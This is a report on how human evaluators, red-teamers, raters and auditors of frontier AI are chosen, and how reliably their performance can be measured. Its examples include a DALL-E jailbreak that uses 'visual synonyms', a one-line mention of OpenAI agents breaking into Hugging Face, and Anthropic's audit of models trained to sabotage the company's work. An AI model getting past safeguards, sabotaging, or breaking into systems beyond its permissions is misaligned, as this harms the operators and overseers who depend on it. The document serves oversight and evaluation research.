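# Selecting human evaluators and red-teamers for frontier AI oversight

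## The people who judge model safety and the three ways they are chosen

Human evaluators and red-teamers examine AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and judge how serious their findings are. Their work matters most for frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, because nobody has yet had time to learn how those models fail. Some of these people work directly for AI companies, and others work for independent research groups, government institutes, auditing firms or labour contractors.

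An employer can choose people to judge model safety in three main ways: by track record (documented results on earlier work of the same kind), by test, or by credential, meaning a degree, licence, certificate, publication or number of years worked that the employer takes as a sign of competence. Psychologists have studied hiring for about a century by recording what employers knew about applicants and then checking how the people they hired performed. Nearly all of that research concerns other occupations, so applying it to AI safety work means reasoning by analogy.

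### Four jobs

A red-teamer tries to make a model behave badly so that its makers can find and fix its flaws. The practice began in military planning and spread to cybersecurity before AI. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes what the company's outside red-teamers submit. A typical finding contains the prompt and the model's response (or a whole conversation), the category of harm, a risk level on a fixed scale such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the red-teamer chose that level. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which no one had intended. Others got past the image generator DALL-E's defences against sexual content by using "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like the forbidden content.

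*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) sorts red-teamers by pay, expertise and relationship to whoever organises the work. Companies hire professionals, such as security analysts and doctors, for their specialist knowledge. Outsourcing firms supply contractors who follow set guidelines for an hourly or per-task rate. Gig workers on platforms such as Prolific take single tasks, and often start with little expertise but can build it up. Volunteers work unpaid, as at the DEF CON security conference in 2023, where members of the public attacked AI models in an open challenge. A selection method that suits a toxicologist hired for weeks may therefore make no sense for a stranger hired for one task.

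An evaluator designs, runs or interprets tests of a model's abilities and safety, though the word is also used for anyone who judges model safety. Red-teamers report findings, which evaluators can turn into measurements that other people can repeat on the next model. For example, red-teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, which writes data as ordinary letters and digits. OpenAI then built evaluations to test whether one model could encrypt or compress a message and a different model could recover it.

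Evaluators work inside the labs, in government AI institutes, at independent groups such as METR and at large contractors. Their work can include investigating incidents as well as running benchmarks. METR, for example, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the job is deciding what to measure. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026), quotes Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, who complains that many evaluations concentrate on performance and never check how often a model writes vulnerable software or how much its answers vary from prompt to prompt.

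Raters have the narrowest task, which is to score or label individual model outputs, for example as harmful or harmless. Their employer can use the labels to train models and check automatic graders. Companies often find raters through contractors and gig platforms. Rating and red-teaming overlap, since a red-teamer who marks a finding "high risk" is rating it.

Finally, an auditor examines the company, checking whether it has the controls it promised, whether they work, and whether anyone fixes the problems they reveal. The auditor then writes a report that customers, boards and regulators can rely on. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in *Fortune*, distinguishes two kinds of people who might do this work. Technical evaluators understand model behaviour and methods of attack. Assurance professionals, who come from fields such as financial reporting and privacy, know how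 to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. Desai considers both necessary and thinks neither background automatically qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict rules about who may provide it, but the distinction is still useful, because someone who is excellent at jailbreaking models may not know how to check whether a company's incident log is complete.

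### What people still decide

Models now do much of the testing themselves. OpenAI already used them this way in its work on DALL-E 3, which Ahmad and colleagues describe. People tested the system freely and found gaps, including misleading images, self-harm imagery and tricks for getting sexual content. OpenAI took the red-teamers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 generate many more like them. For each prompt that broke the rules, a GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused it or rewritten it into something acceptable.

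People still had to make the decisions before and after testing. Before testing, someone has to choose which risks to look for, and Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking what each risk is, whom it would affect, and who or what would pose it. Someone also has to choose which version of the model to test, since a model without its safeguards reveals more about raw ability, while the finished product reveals more about what users will encounter. After testing, a team has to decide whether an existing policy covers each troubling example and whether the example violates it. If no policy applies, the team must write one or change the behaviour it wants from the model. A classifier could not have settled this alone for GPT-4o's voice imitation, which was both a fraud risk and a behaviour the product's makers had never specified.

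Judging severity gets harder as models improve. A person who cannot tell whether a laboratory protocol would work cannot tell how dangerous it is that a model wrote it. In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues listed this among the limitations of red-teaming and expected the knowledge needed for a correct judgement to keep rising. Models have become far more capable since then, so a person who was good enough to judge the models of 2024 may not be good enough now, and employers will find fewer people who are.

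Researchers disagree about how much red-teaming humans should still do. Ahmad and colleagues expect automated red-teaming to save human time for the areas where it is most valuable. Zhang and colleagues worry about how automation will affect red-teamers. They draw a parallel with content moderation, which social media platforms automated to cut costs and increase volume. Badly tuned filters could then send moderators large amounts of wrongly flagged material, and the pressure for speed contributed to high staff turnover. Zhang and colleagues want tools that make red-teamers more skilled, such as software that produces variations on an expert's attack. The parallel is plausible, but it comes from a different job, and their commentary contains no experiment comparing red-teamers who work with and without such tools.

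### Why the hiring is urgent

On 29 September 2026 leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind.) The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checking to which they agreed:

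1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Three of the four layers need people who can judge model safety, and the fourth needs people who can understand their reports.

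The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that each company will form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. That gives the six companies four weeks to hire an auditor, in a field that has not settled who counts as one. Minimum standards for the controls are due a month after that deadline. As Desai points out, the accord leaves open who qualifies to carry out the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both meet its terms with assessments of very different quality.

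The pledges are also voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set date to finish by. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and choose the individual auditors later.

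Illinois has gone further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must pay for an independent audit every year. Companies that qualify later get 90 days to comply. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and that the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York regulate the same kind of company but don't require an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

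The Illinois auditor's job is fairly well defined. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor produces a report on whether the developer complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks, along with recommendations. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the developer must give the auditor access to its files, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes in redacted form. This access is of little use if the auditor cannot tell a serious safety assessment from a superficial one.

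In September, Curi found no agreement on who will judge model safety. Commercial firms such as Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for their clients, and Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Many safety and benchmarking groups already exist, but some White House officials and AI executives see them as too close to the leading labs. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judging what models can do. If the community is that small, the six companies, their auditors and the government will be competing for many of the same people.

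### Track record, test and credential

In one of the stranger ideas in Curi's report, a former Trump adviser called for John Carmack, the programmer famous for the games *Doom* and *Quake*, to step in. This is selection by track record, on the reasoning that someone who has done very difficult technical work for decades will probably be good at judging model safety too. But Carmack is famous for writing software, and a track record in the strict sense consists of results on the same kind of work. Public red-teaming contests with bounty prizes come closer to providing such a record, since they can produce a list of who found which flaws.

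In 2022 OpenAI described how it had used a screening test to select the contractors who labelled outputs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates did a small sample of the job, flagging sensitive passages and ranking model answers. OpenAI favoured those whose choices agreed with its own researchers', which meant treating the researchers' choices as correct.

The Illinois law leans towards credentials. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Experience also counts towards competence, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also sets out qualifications for evaluators. A firm that wants to prove competence to a regulator will most likely rely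 on what it can document, such as its staff's degrees, certificates and years of service.

Real employers rarely stick to one method. In 2023 OpenAI (2023) published an open call for its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts whom it could ask to test new models. It listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry and cybersecurity to child safety and steganography (the hiding of messages inside other messages), and seven criteria for members:

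- demonstrated expertise or experience in a relevant field
- a passion for improving AI safety
- no conflicts of interest
- diverse backgrounds, including traditionally underrepresented groups
- diverse geographic representation
- fluency in more than one language
- technical ability, which was "not required"

The first criterion does not clearly separate credentials from track record. A chemist could meet it with a doctorate, ten years in a laboratory, or a published list of dangerous outputs elicited from earlier models. The first two are credentials, and only the list is a track record of red-teaming. OpenAI did not ask for such a list, and prior experience with AI systems was optional.

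Some of the other criteria do little to predict who will find flaws. Freedom from conflicts of interest affects whether outsiders can trust a finding. Diversity of background and geography is a property of the whole group rather than of any one applicant. Ahmad and colleagues explain that different models need different teams. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity for autonomous or power-seeking behaviour, while for DALL-E 3 it gave more weight to experience with misleading images and bias.

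The seven criteria don't include a test. That may have been reasonable for a network whose members might work as little as five hours a year, since a long examination would have taken more time than the work itself. OpenAI later picked members for each project according to fit. A member's track record in the network could have counted at that stage, but OpenAI planned to emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns, which would work against repeatedly calling on the members who had found the most flaws. Neither the call nor the white paper reports whether people who met the criteria found more flaws, or more serious ones, than other applicants would have.

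### How to tell whether a method works

Suppose an auditing body must hire 10 people from 100 applicants to examine frontier models. It has their CVs and enough money to set a test, and some of them have won bounties. How would it find out whether CVs, test results or bounties deserve the most weight?

A predictor is anything the body knows about an applicant before hiring and uses to forecast performance, such as a test score, a degree or a count of past bounties. To check a predictor, the body needs a performance measure, which is a record of how well each person later did the job. For a red-teamer, that might be the number of confirmed flaws found in a year, weighted by seriousness. Psychologists call this measure "the criterion", which is confusing here because the "criteria" in OpenAI's call are all predictors.

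Validity measures how closely a predictor correlates with later job performance, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). If the body hired ten of 100 applicants using a predictor with a validity of 0, its hires would include, on average, one of the ten who would have performed best. With a validity of 1, they would include all ten. With a validity of 0.5, they would include about three, provided that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. The other seven would mostly be better than the average applicant, so such a predictor is well worth having, though it would still turn away most of the best applicants.

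Reliability, which is separate from validity, is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or another judge makes it. If two examiners read the same applicant's report on a misbehaving model and one gives it nine out of ten while the other gives it four, the grade depends heavily on who marks it. The part of a score that comes from luck predicts nothing, so low reliability lowers validity. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, though. A tape measure gives the same height for an applicant each time, but height has nothing to do with finding flaws in a model.

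Performance measures can be unreliable too. A member of OpenAI's network who tests a model for five hours and finds nothing may be a poor red-teamer, or may have been assigned an area where there was little to find. The result of such a short test mostly reflects chance, so it is a poor basis for an employer to judge the person.

The auditing body could check the reliability of its test this week by having two examiners mark the same papers independently. Checking validity will take longer, because the body must first decide what doing the job well means and then watch people do it, and it will only ever see the ten it hired. The field offers little help with the first step, as Zhang and colleagues observe that red-teaming still has no standard definition of success.

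## Measuring whether an evaluator or red-teamer does the job well

A manager can measure how well red-teamers or evaluators do their job by counting the flaws they find, rating how serious and how new those flaws are, testing them on known faults, comparing their judgements with other people's, or asking their supervisors. Any of these measures can rank people in the wrong order. Few researchers have tested them on people who judge AI safety, so some of the best evidence comes from studies of surgeons, breast-cancer screeners and office managers.

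### Counting flaws

Judging evaluators and red-teamers by a raw count of flaws rewards those who report a lot. The same problem arises in software security, where AI systems now search code for vulnerabilities. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) calls for published results to separate raw candidates from those left after removing duplicates, and to state how many reports the software's maintainers accepted and how long the checking took.

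Suppose one red-teamer submits 60 reports and the developers accept 12 as genuine, while another submits 15 and they accept 10. The first has found more flaws, but if each report takes half an hour to check, the first has also used 30 hours of the developers' time and the second 7.5. The company should prefer the first red-teamer if it is short of findings and the second if it is short of people to check reports.

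Counts also depend on what people had to attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge marks as having produced bad behaviour. They argue that these rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and the rates are valid measurements of those quantities. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on an old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. Red-teaming results often have the same problem, for instance when one team reports its best result from many tries and another reports its first. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 independent tries.

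Chouldechova and colleagues compare models and attack methods, but their argument applies to people too. A red-teamer who tests an early model without safeguards will find more problems than one who tests the finished product. Surgeons have a similar complaint about league tables. According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, differences in patients, hospital resources and referral patterns can substantially affect surgeons' results even after sophisticated statistical adjustment. Hospitals can at least attempt this adjustment using patient records, but red-team managers rarely have comparable data on how hard a model is to break.

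### When the assignment explains the result

Two red-teamers attacking the same model can have different jobs if their instructions tell them to look for different things. Feffer, Qian and colleagues isolated the effect of these instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026). They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers, and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including their length and how narrowly they specified the risk.

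They then ran a simulation. An AI model rewrote the instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers, producing 45 versions that each named one of three areas of harm at one of three levels of detail. The same model played the red-teamer, with the same method and settings throughout. It produced 100 attacks under each version, and the researchers tried each attack on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts.

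The success rate varied with how precisely the instructions named the risk, how long they were, whether they gave examples and whether they defined the harm. A typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. Overall, about 17 per cent of attacks succeeded, and these changes would raise that rate to roughly 20 and 21 per cent respectively. The differences are modest and have nothing to do with the attacker's skill, but an employer might well reward a red-teamer who succeeded 20 per cent of the time over one who succeeded 17 per cent of the time.

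No humans took part in the simulation, and a person might ignore a bad brief or improve on it. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the rest because each came with particular original instructions, so the results could reflect something else about those instructions. The study also doesn't show that skill is unimportant, and the crowdworkers Anthropic used in 2022 differed considerably in skill. Still, the study gives employers a reason to have everyone attack the same model under the same brief for at least part of the year, or to rotate assignments, before comparing people.

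### Serious flaws, new flaws and flaws that matter

An employer could deal with trivial reports by weighting each flaw by its severity. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that test software defences, does this by assigning points to each known vulnerability and adding up the points for those an agent finds. The ranking then depends partly on the point values, so someone has to justify them. For example, if a critical flaw is worth ten minor ones, a person who finds one critical flaw ties with a person who finds ten minor ones.

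Serious flaws are also rare, so luck plays a large part in who finds them. If one red-teamer finds an average of four serious flaws a year and another finds two, the weaker one will equal or beat the stronger in about 27 per cent of years, assuming flaws turn up independently and at a steady rate. An employer who looked at a single year would often promote the wrong person.

This problem can be severe in surgery. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes an analysis by Quinn and colleagues of 30 months of data on 2,724 physicians in 51 Illinois hospitals. The median reliability of the surgeon-level results was 0.1, meaning that about a tenth of the variation in the results reflected real differences between surgeons. When the National Health Service in England began publishing patient death rates for individual surgeons in 2013, critics doubted that surgeons performed particular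 operations often enough for poor performers to stand out. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* cites a warning at the time that the figures could create false complacency. A poor surgeon who has treated too few patients may still have an ordinary death rate.

Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for red-teaming, so it may be better or worse than surgery in this respect. A red-teamer makes many more attempts in a year than a surgeon performs operations, which should help, but attempts on the same model are hardly independent.

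Novelty also depends on what other people find. If two red-teamers find the same flaw in the same week by equally clever means, only the first will have found something new. A company can reduce this unfairness by judging novelty against what was known when each person began. It can also count how many different kinds of flaw a person finds, as *From Controlled to the Wild* does for its agents. But that rewards breadth, and an expert in one dangerous area may do more good than someone who finds a few flaws of many kinds.

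A red-teamer's finding can be new and rated severe but still matter little. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-teaming exercises usually stop when harmful text appears, without checking whether anyone could use it. Red-teamers also rarely report what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift, the ratio of what people achieve with the model to what they achieve with ordinary tools alone. If volunteers complete 40 per cent of a harmless stand-in task using a search engine and 44 per cent with the model's help, the uplift is 1.1. A red-teamer who got that help from the model may have filed a "high risk" report about something that adds little to what a search engine provides.

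Measuring uplift is a good way to tell whether a finding matters, but it is an impractical way to grade employees because the experiments need human volunteers and can take months. A company could run them for a few findings a year to see whose "high risk" reports the results support.

### Planted flaws

None of the measures so far shows what a person missed. An employer can measure this by planting known flaws in the test material and counting how many each person catches.

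The scoring needs at least two numbers. Recall is the share of the planted flaws that a person finds, and precision is the share of the person's reports that match a planted flaw. Someone who faces 20 planted flaws and files 18 reports, 12 of them correct, has a recall of 60 per cent and a precision of 67 per cent. A person who reported everything would have perfect recall, so precision is needed too. Precision can be unfairly low if some reports describe real flaws that the test's makers overlooked, so somebody has to read the reports that match no planted flaw.

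Anthropic has tried a version of this on its own auditing process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and put them alongside two harmless ones. An automated agent probed all five and wrote reports. Bowman, who does similar work in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs and got all five right. The agent's summaries and average scores had exposed only one of the three. Bowman caught the other two by reading individual conversations that the agent had scored as worrying but that didn't stand out in averages over thousands of conversations.

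This is some of the most direct evidence that a human judge adds something to an automated audit, but it is a weak measure of one person's skill. Someone who labelled each of the five models by tossing a coin would get them all right once in 32 attempts, and someone who knew that exactly three were saboteurs would do so once in ten. A company with 40 evaluators should expect at least one perfect score even if they all tossed coins. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide, so the exercise does not test whether an evaluator would catch a deceptive model.

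Breast screening has used planted cases on a much larger scale. A mammogram reader sees few cancers in ordinary work. *Look how far we have come* puts the rate in rich countries at about 8 to 15 per 1,000 women screened, and notes that audits may take several years to classify a reader. Over 1,000 women, the difference between catching 90 per cent of cancers and catching 80 per cent is about one cancer. British readers must therefore also take a test called PERFORMS, which is available twice a year. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes sets of 60 cases with many more difficult cancers than a reader normally sees. When too many healthy women were being called back for further checks, the scheme added an optional set to train readers on features that need no recall.

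A good score on planted cases is some way from proof of good work. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the test scores of 447 breast-screening readers with three years of their actual results. The test score was the "area under the curve", the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one. Readers who caught more cancers in real life scored higher than those who both missed cancers and raised many false alarms. The difference was statistically clear but small. The reported statistics imply that membership of one of four real-life performance groups accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in test scores. Chance variation in the real-life records will have hidden part of the relationship, and *The relationship between breast screening readers'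 real-life performance and their associated performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018) mentions an earlier regional study that found a strong correlation between test scores and cancer detection.

People may also try harder when they know they are being tested. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, distinguish maximum performance, what someone can do with full effort for a short time, from typical performance over a long period. In American military research in the 1980s, soldiers carried out tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off the steps. These tests showed whether soldiers could fix a radio, but gave much less evidence of whether they usually made the effort. The difficulty for an evaluator reading the four-hundredth transcript of the week is likewise keeping up the effort.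 An employer can get closer to measuring typical performance by planting flaws in ordinary work without announcing them, provided someone removes them before they end up in a safety report.

### Agreement with other judges

Planted flaws can test a rater only when there is a right answer. Many safety judgements have no answer that everyone accepts, and employers then tend to judge raters by how closely their scores match those of other raters.

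In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well three certified psychiatrists agreed when rating 360 answers from four AI models. The models were responding to invented messages about mental health, including some about suicide and psychosis. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and whether the model was clear about its own limits. Although they had first spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice ratings, they agreed poorly, with intraclass correlations of 0.09 to 0.30.

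An intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in a set of ratings comes from the things being rated. For the version that Jafari and colleagues used,

ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The intraclass correlation is 1 if raters always agree on each answer's score and the scores vary between answers. It is near 0 if the scores depend almost entirely on who is rating or on chance. It is stricter than an ordinary correlation. If one psychiatrist scores three answers 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is 1 because both sets of scores rise by the same amounts, but the intraclass correlation is 0.67 because the second psychiatrist is always a point harsher. For all the psychiatrists' ratings together it was 0.27, so about 27 per cent of the variation reflected differences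 between the answers.

The coefficient also depends on how much the answers differ. If all four models mostly gave decent answers, even small disagreements between the psychiatrists would outweigh the differences between the answers. This probably accounts for part of the result, since the ratings typically lay only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. But some disagreements were much larger. On whether the model had been clear about its limits, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92 per cent of all answers, and to 96 per cent of those that a colleague had given a 4.

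The psychiatrist explained in an interview that, for a good mark, the model had to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the model suggested professional help and didn't claim to be offering therapy. They disagreed about what a model should do, and neither was careless.

### Whether disagreement is error

Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement carries information and that averaging destroys it. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another gives a 2, the average is 3, a score neither psychiatrist thinks is right. An employer who graded raters by their agreement with the group would mark down the strict one, who may be right. OpenAI's screening test for its InstructGPT contractors has the same drawback, since it selects people who share the standards of the company's researchers. Some differences between raters also correlate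 with their demographic backgrounds.

The objection is strong, but it doesn't make all disagreement valuable. The dispute over disclaimers is about policy, and a company could settle it by writing down whether a model must say it is an AI. Raters could then apply the rule whether or not they liked it. Other disagreements come from tiredness or misreading, and an employer can look for these by having raters score some of the same answers again a few weeks later. A rater who gives an answer a 2 and then a 5 probably doesn't have a standard, but one who gives it a 2 both times does, even if it is an unusual one.

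Measuring agreement with an average can also make a judge look better than it is. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants help users stay in charge of their own lives, for example by asking users what they mean or leaving major decisions to them. OpenAI's o3 model scored the assistants' answers. To check its scores, the researchers had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 of the answers, with about five workers rating each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model scored 0.58 against the workers' average, while single workers scored an average of 0.32 against the mean of the other workers.

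The model's ratings were closer to the crowd's, but that doesn't show it was the better judge. Each worker's rating reflects personal quirks and random slips as well as whatever the workers have in common, and averaging removes much of the quirks and slips. A model that made few random slips could therefore beat most single workers without understanding the question any better. If the workers shared a misunderstanding, a model with the same misunderstanding would score higher still. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth. The researchers tended to side with the model when they read cases where it and the workers differed, though they had also written the marking scheme it was following.

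Agreement with a crowd is a particularly poor way to grade experts, because a toxicologist who spots a danger that five laypeople missed will look like the worst rater of the six.

### How many raters it takes

Where disagreement does come from random error, more raters will help. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much. If one rater's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

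*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The psychiatrists' figures of 0.09 to 0.30 are for a single rater. With *r* = 0.30, the average of three raters reaches a reliability of 0.56, nine raters reach 0.79 and ten reach 0.81, so an employer who wanted 0.80 would need about ten psychiatrists for every answer. Jafari and colleagues also report reliabilities for the average of all three raters, which closely match the formula. The last column below applies the formula to some of their other factors.

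| What the psychiatrists rated | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Clarity about the model's limits | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |

Hardly anyone will pay 18 psychiatrists to judge how harmful one answer is, and doing so might not help. The formula assumes that the extra raters resemble the first ones and that their errors are independent. If psychiatrists fall into strict and lenient camps, the average of 42 of them will be very stable, but it will mostly depend on how many of each camp the company hired.

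These figures are for single answers. Someone's record over hundreds of answers can be much more reliable, because random errors cancel out across answers as they do across raters. A person's tendency to be strict would remain in the record as a stable trait, and employers may differ on whether they want it.

### Supervisors' ratings

Most research on hiring avoids, or at least hides, these difficulties by asking supervisors how well their staff perform. A supervisor can allow for a hard assignment or an unlucky year, and can credit work that no count captures, such as helping a colleague reproduce a flaw.

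Supervisors also disagree with each other. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt pooled the available studies in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) and put the reliability of one supervisor's overall rating at 0.52. Supervisors agreed with themselves more than with each other, so much of the disagreement came from stable personal opinions. Researchers used 0.52 for decades. Zhou and colleagues revised it to 0.65 in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), using 132 samples and a method that stops a few very large studies from dominating the result. They found a reliability of 0.57 for managers' jobs and 0.68 for other jobs, and advise researchers to use a figure for the particular job rather than the overall average.

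No such figure appears to exist for AI evaluators, and theirs could easily be lower than the figure for other jobs. *E pluribus unum*, which criticises relying on supervisors' ratings alone, lists supervisors' opportunity to observe the work among the things that distort those ratings. A supervisor cannot tell from a red-teamer's reports which flaws the red-teamer overlooked. A supervisor without a biology degree may be unable to tell whether a biologist's warning was perceptive or alarmist, and could end up rating how confidently the biologist wrote it. An outside expert who works five hours a year may effectively have no supervisor.

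An employer can make ratings more reliable by having two supervisors rate each person independently. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this would raise reliability from 0.52 to 0.68, or from 0.65 to 0.79. The employer could also measure how closely its own supervisors agree.

### What a noisy measure does to validity

An unreliable performance measure makes every hiring method look worse than it is. Psychologists call this attenuation:

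observed validity = true validity × √reliability

The true validity is the correlation the employer would find if it could measure performance without random error. Suppose a test for red-teamers has a true validity of 0.40, which would make it a good test. If the employer checks it against a performance measure with a reliability of 0.20, the observed validity will be 0.40 × √0.20, or about 0.18. If the employer used supervisors' ratings with a reliability of 0.65, the observed validity would be about 0.32.

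The employer could easily abandon a good test because of that 0.18. It would also need many more people to detect a relationship. A study needs about 47 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40 at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 240 to have the same chance with a correlation of 0.18. That may be more red-teamers than most employers will ever have.

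Researchers often use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed validity by the square root of the reliability to estimate the true validity. The estimate therefore depends on the reliability they assume. For assessment centres, where candidates for management jobs carry out simulated tasks, changing only that assumption moved the estimate up and then back down. Sackett and colleagues first estimated a validity of 0.29, assuming a reliability of 0.60. They raised it to 0.33 after an early version of Zhou and colleagues' work put the reliability of managers' ratings at 0.46. The published version gives a reliability of 0.57, and the same calculation then yields a validity of 0.30.

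The correction deals only with random error. If a company always gives its most impressive recruits the easiest models to break, those recruits will have high flaw counts every year. The counts will look reliable, so the formula will adjust them very little, and whatever impressed the company at the interview will seem to predict talent.

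## How well hiring methods predict later performance

An employer with 50 evaluators can't learn much by checking its hiring methods against its own staff's performance, so psychologists pool small studies from many employers. The pooled results favour methods built around the job, such as structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. They give little support to counting years of experience. All the results come from occupations other than AI safety.

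### Pooling small studies

Researchers began testing hiring methods in the first decade of the twentieth century, and by the 1920s their results clearly disagreed. The same test for the same job could look excellent at one company and useless at another. Psychologists attributed this to subtle differences between workplaces until the late 1970s, when researchers realised that most of the disagreement came from statistical flaws in the studies, above all chance, since a typical study had only 40 to 70 employees (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*).

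Chance greatly affects a test's measured validity when the sample is this small. Suppose the true validity is 0.30 and many companies each check the test on 55 employees. One company in 20 will get a result outside the range from about 0.04 to 0.52, and many of the others will also be badly misled.

Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies, reduces this problem. SIOP, the professional society for psychologists who study work, describes four steps. Researchers choose which hiring methods and outcomes to examine, collect correlations from earlier studies, correct them for known flaws, and combine the results. They usually correct for unreliable performance measures and for range restriction, the narrowing of differences among people an employer has already selected. These corrections can change the result considerably. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General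 Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation between mental ability tests and job performance was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after.

Researchers can also calculate how much the results would vary by chance alone. Any variation beyond that suggests that the method works better in some places than in others.

### The old and new estimates

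Schmidt and Hunter summarised 85 years of this research, and their figures became the standard. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered most of them, largely because they judged that earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction. The last column below shows how low validity may fall in practice, with about one setting in ten expected to fall below that figure.

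| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Scored life history | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 (later 0.23, then 0.22) | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
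| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

A work sample is a test in which the candidate does part of the job under standard conditions. A scored life history (psychologists say "empirically keyed biodata") is a questionnaire about the candidate's past, with each answer weighted by how well it separated good workers from poor ones in earlier data. Integrity tests are designed to predict theft, sabotage and similar misconduct, but they also predict performance in general.

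The two rows for interviews matter most to an employer with little money. Interviews in which the interviewer chats with each candidate and forms an impression have a validity of 0.19. Preparing the questions and scoring in advance more than doubles that on average, and the interview doesn't have to take longer.

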